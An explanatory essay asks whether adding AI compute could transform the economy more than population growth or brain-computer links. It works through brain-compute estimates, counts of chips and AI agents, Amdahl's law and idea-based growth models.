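# Does computing power alone make AI transformative? A comparison with more people and with brain-computer links

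## The question and the three ways to add thinking capacity

A society's thinking capacity is the amount of mental work its people and machines can do in a given time, such as diagnosing illnesses, designing engines, proving theorems, and answering customers. There are three ways to add to it. Companies can build more computers and run artificial intelligence (AI) on them. The population can grow. Engineers can also connect brains directly to computers, with a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both.

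Many people who work on AI expect it to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yet a computer that does as much arithmetic per second as a human brain, on any estimate of the brain's speed, seems to add at most one thinker. The world already had 8.25 billion people in October 2025, 69 million more than a year earlier, according to United Nations figures in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. That is about 190,000 more people a day, so a million such computers would match a little over five days of population growth. Why should the computers matter more than the additional people?

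### Compute, training and inference

Compute is short for computing power. Engineers measure a chip's compute in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) and a finished job's compute in total operations (FLOP). AI models use compute for training and inference. Training produces the model. Its developer passes enormous quantities of text and other data through a program and repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the trained model to do a task. A developer pays for training once and can then run many copies, or running instances, of the model, each able to work on its own task.

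Adding people is slow because each one needs about twenty years of care and schooling and has to be taught from scratch. The United Nations (2024) expects the world population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, only about a quarter above today's level, and then shrink slightly.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the number of human researchers worldwide grows by at most 4% a year. For AI, they estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen roughly tenfold a year, while the compute available for inference has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these trends would allow 25 times as many equally able copies every year. If that pace held, a million copies would grow to outnumber humanity in under three years.

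The 25-fold yearly growth may well not hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower growth over the coming decade, averaging a little over tenfold a year if AI improves only as far as scaling allows. The comparison also favors AI, since it counts every gain in AI efficiency but not the better instruments and software that human researchers get each year. More importantly here, most of the 25-fold growth comes from more efficient models rather than extra hardware, and so largely from algorithmic progress, meaning software improvements that let the same compute achieve more. If only hardware grew, at 2.5-fold a year, the same million copies would take almost ten years to outnumber people.

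### Powerful AI, and what compute does not supply

A copy is only as useful as the model behind it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) the kind of model that would matter most, which he calls powerful AI. The description has six parts:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, enough to prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
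- It has every means of working that a person at a remote desk has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
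- The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or together on one, as people do.

Amodei's short version is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The economists Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that such a technology exists and work out what would follow for their own fields, as they explain in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

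Compute directly determines how many copies of a model can run and, within limits, how fast they run. Larger models tend to run more slowly and better chips run them faster, and Amodei judged in 2024 that the two effects had roughly canceled out. Skill and knowledge come from training, which requires data and algorithms as well as compute. Goals depend on what the developer trains the model to do and how well the training works. Access to the world comes from people, who have to give the model an account, a budget or a robot arm.

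### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is usually defined by comparison with past revolutions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, adopts this wording. Economists measure it by economic growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had set the threshold for transformative AI at 20 to 30%, roughly ten times the present rate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also required output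 to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound after a crash does not count.

The difference between 3% and 30% annual growth is larger than it looks because growth compounds. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is a third larger after ten. At 30% a year, it doubles in just over two and a half years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten.

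Not everyone uses Davidson's 30% threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of AI as transformative in the most extreme of its three scenarios, where growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. That rate would double output in five years but fall short of Davidson's threshold. Forecasters who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether to call it transformative. Either rate would be a sharp break from US growth, which has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

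### More thinkers, faster thinkers, better thinkers

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine the country of geniuses as 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who think ten times as fast as everyone else. He thinks this should alarm a national security adviser. The world's population grows by 50 million about every nine months without alarming security advisers, so the number of people is not what makes the imagined country different.

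The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, summarizes as follows. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it gets stronger as their number grows or their organization improves. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

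A fast thinker can generally match a group with the same total capacity, because one thinker doesn't have to divide the task or communicate with others. For example, a person working at ten times the speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. Groups do benefit from members who know different things, though a fast thinker could also try different approaches in turn.

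Better thinking is even harder to replace with more thinkers. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, played against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analyzed them and voted. Kasparov won. This was only one game, and voting is a crude way to pool a crowd's knowledge, but it isn't obvious that any number of average players could match Kasparov. Better thinking is also hard to replace with speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind very fast and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

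Population growth adds thinkers with the speed and spread of talent that people already have. More compute adds copies of an AI system and can make them faster, and the copies may also get better if developers use some of the compute for training. A brain-computer link adds no thinkers, but it could make an existing person faster by letting the person and the machine exchange information more quickly, or perhaps better if the machine took over part of the thinking.

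In his 1993 essay, Vinge had already considered thinking machines alongside brain-computer links. He listed four routes to intelligence beyond the human level: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The list does not include a larger population. Vinge wrote that all the routes except the biological one depend in large part on better computer hardware. Because hardware was improving steadily, he expected intelligence beyond the human level to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier way to reach it than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

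Vinge was more guarded about direct links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He called adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones "vastly more intractable". He also did not think hardware alone would produce machine minds. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so that machine minds would arrive only once computers were well past the power of a brain, and he described a possible future in which hardware becomes very powerful but no machine mind ever emerges.

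### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

How much an extra thinker adds also depends on what there is to work with. A gas oven and an electric oven are substitutes, since more of one makes up for less of the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, since each is worth more when there is more of the other. If a bakery has three bakers and one oven that is full all day, the oven is the bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others hardly raises output. A second oven would then add a great deal, while a fourth baker, or a baker who kneads ten times as fast, would add almost nothing.

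Amodei makes the same point with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has no spare planes. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task would benefit from more intelligence, given everything else that limits it, such as slow experiments or missing data.

Economists disagree about which input limits economic output. Agrawal and colleagues describe human intelligence as the bottleneck in today's economy, and if they are right, adding thinking capacity would be very valuable. Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links. This is strong evidence that computing power alone does not transform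 an economy, but weaker evidence about powerful AI, because the computers of those fifty years did only narrow tasks. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would also do work such as deciding which matrix to invert.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic of this problem for programs that split their work among several processors. Suppose someone makes a share *s* of a job go *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *s*, and the faster part now takes *s*/*k*. The whole job therefore speeds up by

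speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks, with 80 weeks of desk work (reading, planning, calculating and writing) and 20 weeks of waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that does the desk work ten times faster cuts the 80 weeks to 8. The project then takes 28 weeks, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Doing the desk work a hundred times faster brings the total to 20.8 weeks. Even infinitely fast desk work would leave the 20 weeks of waiting, so the project can never go more than five times faster.

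Suppose that the AI system, still ten times faster, could also take over half of the waiting, perhaps by simulating some of the cells. Then 90 weeks shrink to 9, the other 10 remain, and the project takes 19 weeks. Infinite speed on the desk work alone would still leave 20 weeks of waiting. The economist Benjamin Jones reached a similar conclusion about research in general. As Agrawal and colleagues summarize it, covering many tasks matters more than superhuman ability at a few.

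The same ceiling turns up in models of whole economies. Korinek and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily one can replace another, is 0.5. At exactly that value, if AI multiplies some tasks and the amount of every other task stays fixed, their equation for output becomes Amdahl's formula, with *s* as the share of spending that goes to the multiplied tasks. But published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and above one there is no ceiling.

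Amdahl's law also describes a single job with fixed steps. A laboratory with enough incubators could start a hundred projects at once and have a hundred results after the same 20 weeks. Many copies can therefore produce more discoveries per year even where they can't speed up any single discovery. The steps can also change. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects greater intelligence to make it possible to work around them over time, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Much of the disagreement between people who expect a very large effect and people who expect bottlenecks is about how large *s* can become, and how soon.

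Comparing computers, people and brain links therefore depends on five questions besides how many of each there are. How much thinking does one more unit add, and does computing power equal to a brain's do the work of one person, less than one, or several? How fast can the supply grow, given that making chips, raising children and performing brain surgery take very different amounts of time? What does a unit cost to produce and maintain? How well do the units work together, given that a thousand copies of one model may share a blind spot and a thousand people may spend much of their time coordinating? What else do they need before their thinking is useful, such as laboratories, electricity, data, permission or time?

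## Engineering estimates of how many people's thinking the world's chips could supply

Counting chips as people requires an estimate of how much arithmetic it would take to do a brain's work. Nobody can measure this directly in a brain, because neurons don't do arithmetic the way chips do. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would let a computer do any mental task that a human brain can do, given the right software. In the summary of his findings, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) is enough. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

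Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain why "enough" is a weaker claim than "equivalent". If the only bridge in town contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's compute

Carlsmith puts the most weight on an estimate that adds up the signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On average, a neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so spikes reach synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each arrival, it must perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second (FLOP/s). It must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

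This method, which Carlsmith calls mechanistic, assumes that events inside a cell matter to a task only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a computer can skip most of the chemistry. He also assumes that learning requires no computation beyond this estimate, partly because many of its processes are slow, and that other forms of signaling, such as local electric fields, add little. If single neurons are much more complicated than this, the estimate rises steeply. One study used a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and using that much computation for every neuron could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch, so a computer might need less than 10¹³ FLOP/s to do the same tasks. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number more convincing than those for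 a higher one.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does at the back of the eye, takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use, neurons or synapses, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second by Moravec's estimate. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output use something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

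Scaling up from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, gives a lower estimate. An image-recognition network can sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories with about 10⁹ operations. People recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling by neuron count alone would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is probably too low, since the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. The functional method assumes that the program does everything the tissue does and that the rest of the brain resembles the sample.

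Carlsmith's limit method caps the brain's computation using the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this limit to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation would erase. His last method, which he discusses only briefly, estimates how much the brain computes from the amount of information moving around it.

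### Could a cleverer program need less?

About 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the speed of a high-end gaming graphics card, could plausibly be more than enough to match one person's thinking. A program doesn't have to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. For example, the brain may represent an idea as a scattered pattern of active cells, but a program can give the idea a serial number. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, also form small columns of about a hundred cells, and a programmer who knew what a column does might need only a few instructions to do the same.

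Language models give this view some support. On the 10¹⁴ estimate, two passes through GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, take perhaps a tenth of the arithmetic that the brain's language areas do in a third of a second. The two seem to accomplish similar amounts of thinking, although that is a loose judgment.

The main objection is that a chip's rated speed is misleading for this kind of work. Graphics chips reach that speed only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. If a program stored them as dense tables, most of its multiplications would be by zero, which could push the requirement back up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Memory is also a limit, because if each operation needs about one byte of stored data, 10¹⁴ operations a second require moving 10¹⁴ bytes a second. A gaming card moves about 10¹² bytes a second, so the job would take about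 a hundred cards.

Both calculations assume that the program copies the brain's wiring, whereas the case for 10¹⁴ depends on a program that does not. Neuroscientists don't know enough about what the cortex computes to settle the matter. The brain's many synapses may be an inefficient way to store modest amounts of information. Or they may be what allows people to learn from so few examples, in which case a leaner program would lose some of that ability.

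### Converting the world's chips into brains

The number of chips is much less uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the conversion compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second at its peak. For an H100, the peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The conversion to brains is then

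brain-equivalents = H100-equivalents × FLOP/s per H100 ÷ FLOP/s per brain

The 16 million running chips could do 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Dividing by Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain gives 32 million brain-equivalents. By the same estimate, the brains of the world's 8.25 billion people together do 8.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 260 times as much as the chips.

| If a brain's work takes | Chips running at the end of 2025 equal | As a share of world population |
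|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 3.2 billion brains | 39% |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 32 million brains | 0.4% |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 320,000 brains | 0.004% |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 32 brains | practically zero |

Most of Epoch AI's chip estimates are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 either way. Carlsmith's main range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so almost all the uncertainty in the result comes from the brain estimate. The chip total has also grown since. If it grew 2.6- to 3.3-fold in 2026, in line with recent growth, 42 to 53 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of the year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, they would match the computing power of 83 to 106 million brains, a little over 1% of humanity.

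These totals are on the high side. They use peak speeds, but Epoch AI estimates that chips answering users' requests achieve only around 5 to 30% of their peak, which would reduce the 32 million brain-equivalents to between 2 and 10 million. The totals also assume 8-bit arithmetic. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the same hardware could run only about half as many brains if they needed 16-bit numbers. Finally, many of the chips are used for tasks unlike human thinking. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of the rest was used to select advertisements and videos for people's feeds.

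### Counting text and memory

Another approach is to count how much work existing models do, instead of estimating how much computing power a brain needs. Epoch AI did this in October 2025 for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It measured work in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes one at a time. Based on OpenAI's hardware and the number of ChatGPT messages, it estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day.

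People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million digital workers. But a model's token may be worth less than a person's, so the researchers also looked at software tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, or 3 to 33 times as many as an hour of human thought. This lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million digital workers. Combining the two approaches, the researchers estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

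Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. However, the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and the researchers stressed that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

A later estimate starts from the supply of the special fast memory that AI chips need, which limits how many chips companies can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many chips could be equipped with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. For the most capable models, the result is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents, the range given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents can work nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate their hours with those of 140 to 700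 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, and together they would work as many hours as 8 billion people. Choosing a different model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58 on the same chips.

### Why the counts disagree

Epoch AI also estimated how many workers OpenAI's 2025 hardware could supply by comparing its computing power with the brain's. Assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the estimate was about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than the 7 million from counting tokens.

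Most of the gap arises because a language model can match the pace of a person's inner speech with little arithmetic. GPT-5 uses roughly 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and a person's inner speech runs at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. Matching that pace takes 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, 200 to 1,200 times less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The token count also compares a full day of machine output with an eight-hour human shift, which triples the number of workers. GPT-5's wordiness on the METR tasks narrows the gap somewhat.

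There are two possible explanations for why the model's thinking takes so much less computation than Carlsmith's central figure. The figure may be far too high, as the case for a cleverer program suggests. Or producing text at the speed of thought may be only a small part of what a brain does, since a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning from experience. We can't tell which is right by counting tokens, because the count leaves out every task the model fails at.

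If total chip sales grew 2.6-fold in both 2026 and 2027, they would reach about 135 million H100-equivalents, or 270 million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. The memory-based count of 33 to 171 million agents is lower because an agent working through a long document or a large program has to keep a lot of text in memory, and a chip can run out of memory, or of speed in reading it, while much of its arithmetic capacity is idle. Li and Bye also count each agent as one however fast it works, while the token count would treat an agent that works at ten times human speed as ten people.

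### How fast a single copy thinks

All the counts so far measure throughput, the total amount of thinking that all copies do per second. They don't measure how fast one copy can follow a single train of thought, and a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to that. An H100 runs nearly two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires about once a second or less on average, but this doesn't mean that AI systems think billions of times faster than people.

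A language model must finish each token before starting the next, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory. For a model with 50 billion parameters that fill 50 gigabytes, an H100 chip could do the arithmetic for 20,000 tokens a second. But the chip reads only about 3.3 terabytes of memory a second. It can therefore read the whole model 67 times a second, which limits a single conversation to 67 tokens a second.

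The operator can use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving about 300 conversations at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them. This multiplies throughput by about 300 but doesn't make any single conversation faster. To speed up a conversation, the operator can split the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of it. Adding chips stops helping when the time they take to exchange results cancels the gain.

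Sixty-seven tokens a second is about eight times the human rate of 8 tokens a second. But this advantage disappears if the model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to finish the same task, and that ratio is well within the range GPT-5 showed on the METR tasks.

Forecasts for later systems go further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This depends on specialized chips and large gains in efficiency. These copies would have the same throughput as 50 million running at human speed, but they could complete a year of step-by-step reasoning in about a week.

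### When the totals would cross

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth has slowed more recently, to 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The human population grows by about 0.8% a year. A gigawatt-scale data center takes only about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest one known, in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or 3 million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

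New chips may already add as many brain-equivalents each year as population growth adds people. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year were new. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, they equal 27 million brains, compared with a population increase of about 69 million. Sales of new compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If they did so again in 2026, chips would add 67 million brain-equivalents this year, nearly matching the increase in population.

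The total capacity of the world's chips is further from that of all human brains. If chip capacity keeps growing by 2.6 to 3.3 times a year from 16 million running H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would overtake humanity's between late 2030 and late 2031. Assuming 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, this would happen around the end of 2026, and assuming 10¹⁷, between 2034 and 2036. Capacity growing this fast increases tenfold in two to two and a half years, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by only that much. Even across this wide range of brain estimates, chips would overtake humanity within about a decade if the trend holds.

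The trend would be very expensive to maintain. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so spending has to grow by about 68% a year for new compute to grow 2.5-fold a year. AI companies and their computing suppliers are on course to spend close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Five more years of 68% growth would raise annual spending to about $13 trillion, more than a tenth of today's world output. If performance per dollar improves by only 30% a year, its longer-run pace, spending would have to reach twice that. Epoch AI's Josh You notes that capital spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. He argues that the leading AI labs could sustain their recent growth for long only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

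Electricity is another obstacle. At the crossing, the world would need more than 4 billion H100-equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts of data center capacity for each one in 2025. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient every year, the total would still be around 700 to 1,000 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the entire United States.

Chip production also depends on a handful of companies. TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. All of them have to expand together. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still considers it feasible for the trends to last until 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, but says automated research could speed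 the trends up instead.

Investors' confidence depends on whether customers want that many agents. Li and Bye estimate that selling a fifth of the projected compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Li and Bye think a glut is possible. However, Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

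A slowdown would be more likely to delay the crossing than prevent it. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and each brain is counted as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the totals for chips and brains would meet around 2036 with chips improving by 49% a year, or around 2040 with chips improving by 30% a year. Subtracting worn-out chips would make both dates somewhat later. The crossing would never happen only if chip progress stalled or governments restricted production.

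The number of agents could grow faster than raw compute. Li's index of the capacity to run agents, which includes memory and the links between chips, rose 4.6-fold in the same year that raw compute rose 2.6-fold. Algorithmic progress adds to this growth.

### From arithmetic to work

In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 400 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. It cost about $1 billion, but no program existed that could make it do the work of even one ordinary office worker. Carlsmith warned that having hardware that could run a brain-like program is very different from having the program.

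Training such a program also takes far more computation than running it briefly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself to master the board game Go. Chip counts also leave out the data needed for training.

Counts of digital workers avoid Fugaku's problem because they start from models that already do useful work. But they assume that every unit is as good as a worker at the task in hand. *Counting AGIs* estimates that a hundred million AI systems as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. If the model can't do a task at all, running more copies of it doesn't help.

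## Economic models of more people and of machine workers

Extra workers add to output by making more things, and some also add to it by coming up with new ideas. Unlike a machine, a better way of making steel can be used in many factories at once, which is why economists call ideas nonrival. In a review of growth models, Jones explains that nonrival ideas lead to increasing returns. Twice as many people with twice as much equipment can produce more than twice as much, because they all draw on a larger stock of ideas. How much more they produce depends on how effort turns into ideas.

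### The idea production function

Growth models commonly describe this with one equation, in which ^ means "to the power of":

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, meaning how much a given amount of labor and equipment can produce. The left side is the technology that researchers add per year. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

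The exponent λ sets the parallelization penalty, the loss when many workers share a task. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. At λ = 0.75, some researchers chase the same discoveries, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only about 1.7, and having a hundred times as many multiplies it by about 32.

The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past ideas help, as computers have helped chemists. If φ is negative, the search gets harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

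Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = θ × L^λ / A^(1 − φ)

For growth to stay steady, the top of this fraction has to grow exactly as fast as the bottom. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn, while the bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting these equal gives

g = λn / (1 − φ)

This holds as long as φ is below 1. Long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how productive they are or how many there are, since neither θ nor L appears in the result.

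Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, estimated 1 − φ for the US economy by comparing research effort with productivity growth since 1930. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites their work for values of 3.1 if there is no parallelization penalty (λ = 1) and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is then 0.32 or 0.31. The choice of λ hardly changes the ratio because the ratio is roughly the past growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. An earlier draft of the paper by Bloom and colleagues put 1 − φ at 3.4, which gives a ratio of 0.29 if λ is 1.

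Individual fields differ widely from this average. In the same draft, 1 − φ is 0.2 for computer chips and, by one measure, 7.2 for corn. With no parallelization penalty, doubling the number of researchers would eventually make chips 32 times as dense but raise corn yields by only 10%.

### One doubling, or a doubling every year

With a ratio of 0.32, technology in the long run is proportional to L^0.32, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

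The gain takes decades to arrive. Suppose the number of researchers grows 4% a year, about its historical pace, so that technology grows 1.3% a year. If the number of researchers then doubles overnight and keeps growing at 4%, technology at first grows 2.6% a year, assuming no parallelization penalty. After ten years it is about 10% ahead of where it would have been, and after thirty years 19%. As ideas get harder to find, growth falls back to 1.3% and the lead levels off at 25%.

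If the whole population doubled, there would also be twice as many people making things. If equipment and natural resources kept pace, total output would end up 2.5 times as large and output per person 25% higher.

Suppose the number of researchers doubles every year. Each doubling eventually adds another 25% to the level of technology, so technology comes to grow 25% a year. The formula gives 22% because it uses continuous rates. Doubling in a year is a continuous rate of 69%, and 0.32 × 69% is 22%, which compounds to 25% over a year. Growth would take about four years to get halfway to its new rate. After ten years, technology would be 3.7 times its starting level, compared with 1.14 times without the doublings. A 3.7-fold rise would take about a century at the old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise calculates that research effort has to grow by around 100% a year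 to fit a century of progress into a decade.

Even a very large one-time increase in researchers can't match sustained growth. A hundredfold increase in researchers would eventually make technology 4.4 times as advanced. A stock that doubles every year grows a hundredfold in under seven years and then keeps growing.

By the same arithmetic, if brain-computer links made every researcher in the world 50% more productive, the level of technology would end up about 14% higher, but long-run growth would not change. The links would have to keep improving to raise growth permanently.

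Population growth of 0.8% a year would support technology growth of only about 0.26% a year. Technology has grown faster than that because the number of researchers has risen faster than the population, which can't go on forever. There is still some room for more researchers, and Jones points to undiscovered talent in China and India, and among women. But once the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero, although discoveries continue.

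If AI copies could do all research and their number grew 25-fold a year, the pace described at the start of this comparison, technology would nearly triple every year according to the formula. That figure is not very reliable, because the estimate of 0.32 comes from decades in which research effort grew about 4% a year, and nobody has seen what happens when it grows hundreds of times faster.

### Do copies get in each other's way?

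The parallelization penalty could be smaller for AI copies than for people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent penalty to a decline in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to go into research first, so a growing field has to recruit less able ones. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so adding more doesn't lower the average. Another part of the penalty comes from slow communication. In an Epoch AI discussion, a speaker notes that a big project is hard to divide among people who barely understand one another's parts. AI systems might be able to share much more of what they know.

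On the other hand, identical copies may be more likely than people to try the same approach. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. To allow for this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* tests a more pessimistic version of the equation, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to growth instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase would raise technology growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. With λ = 0.75 in the ordinary equation, the same increase would at first make progress almost 180,000 times faster.

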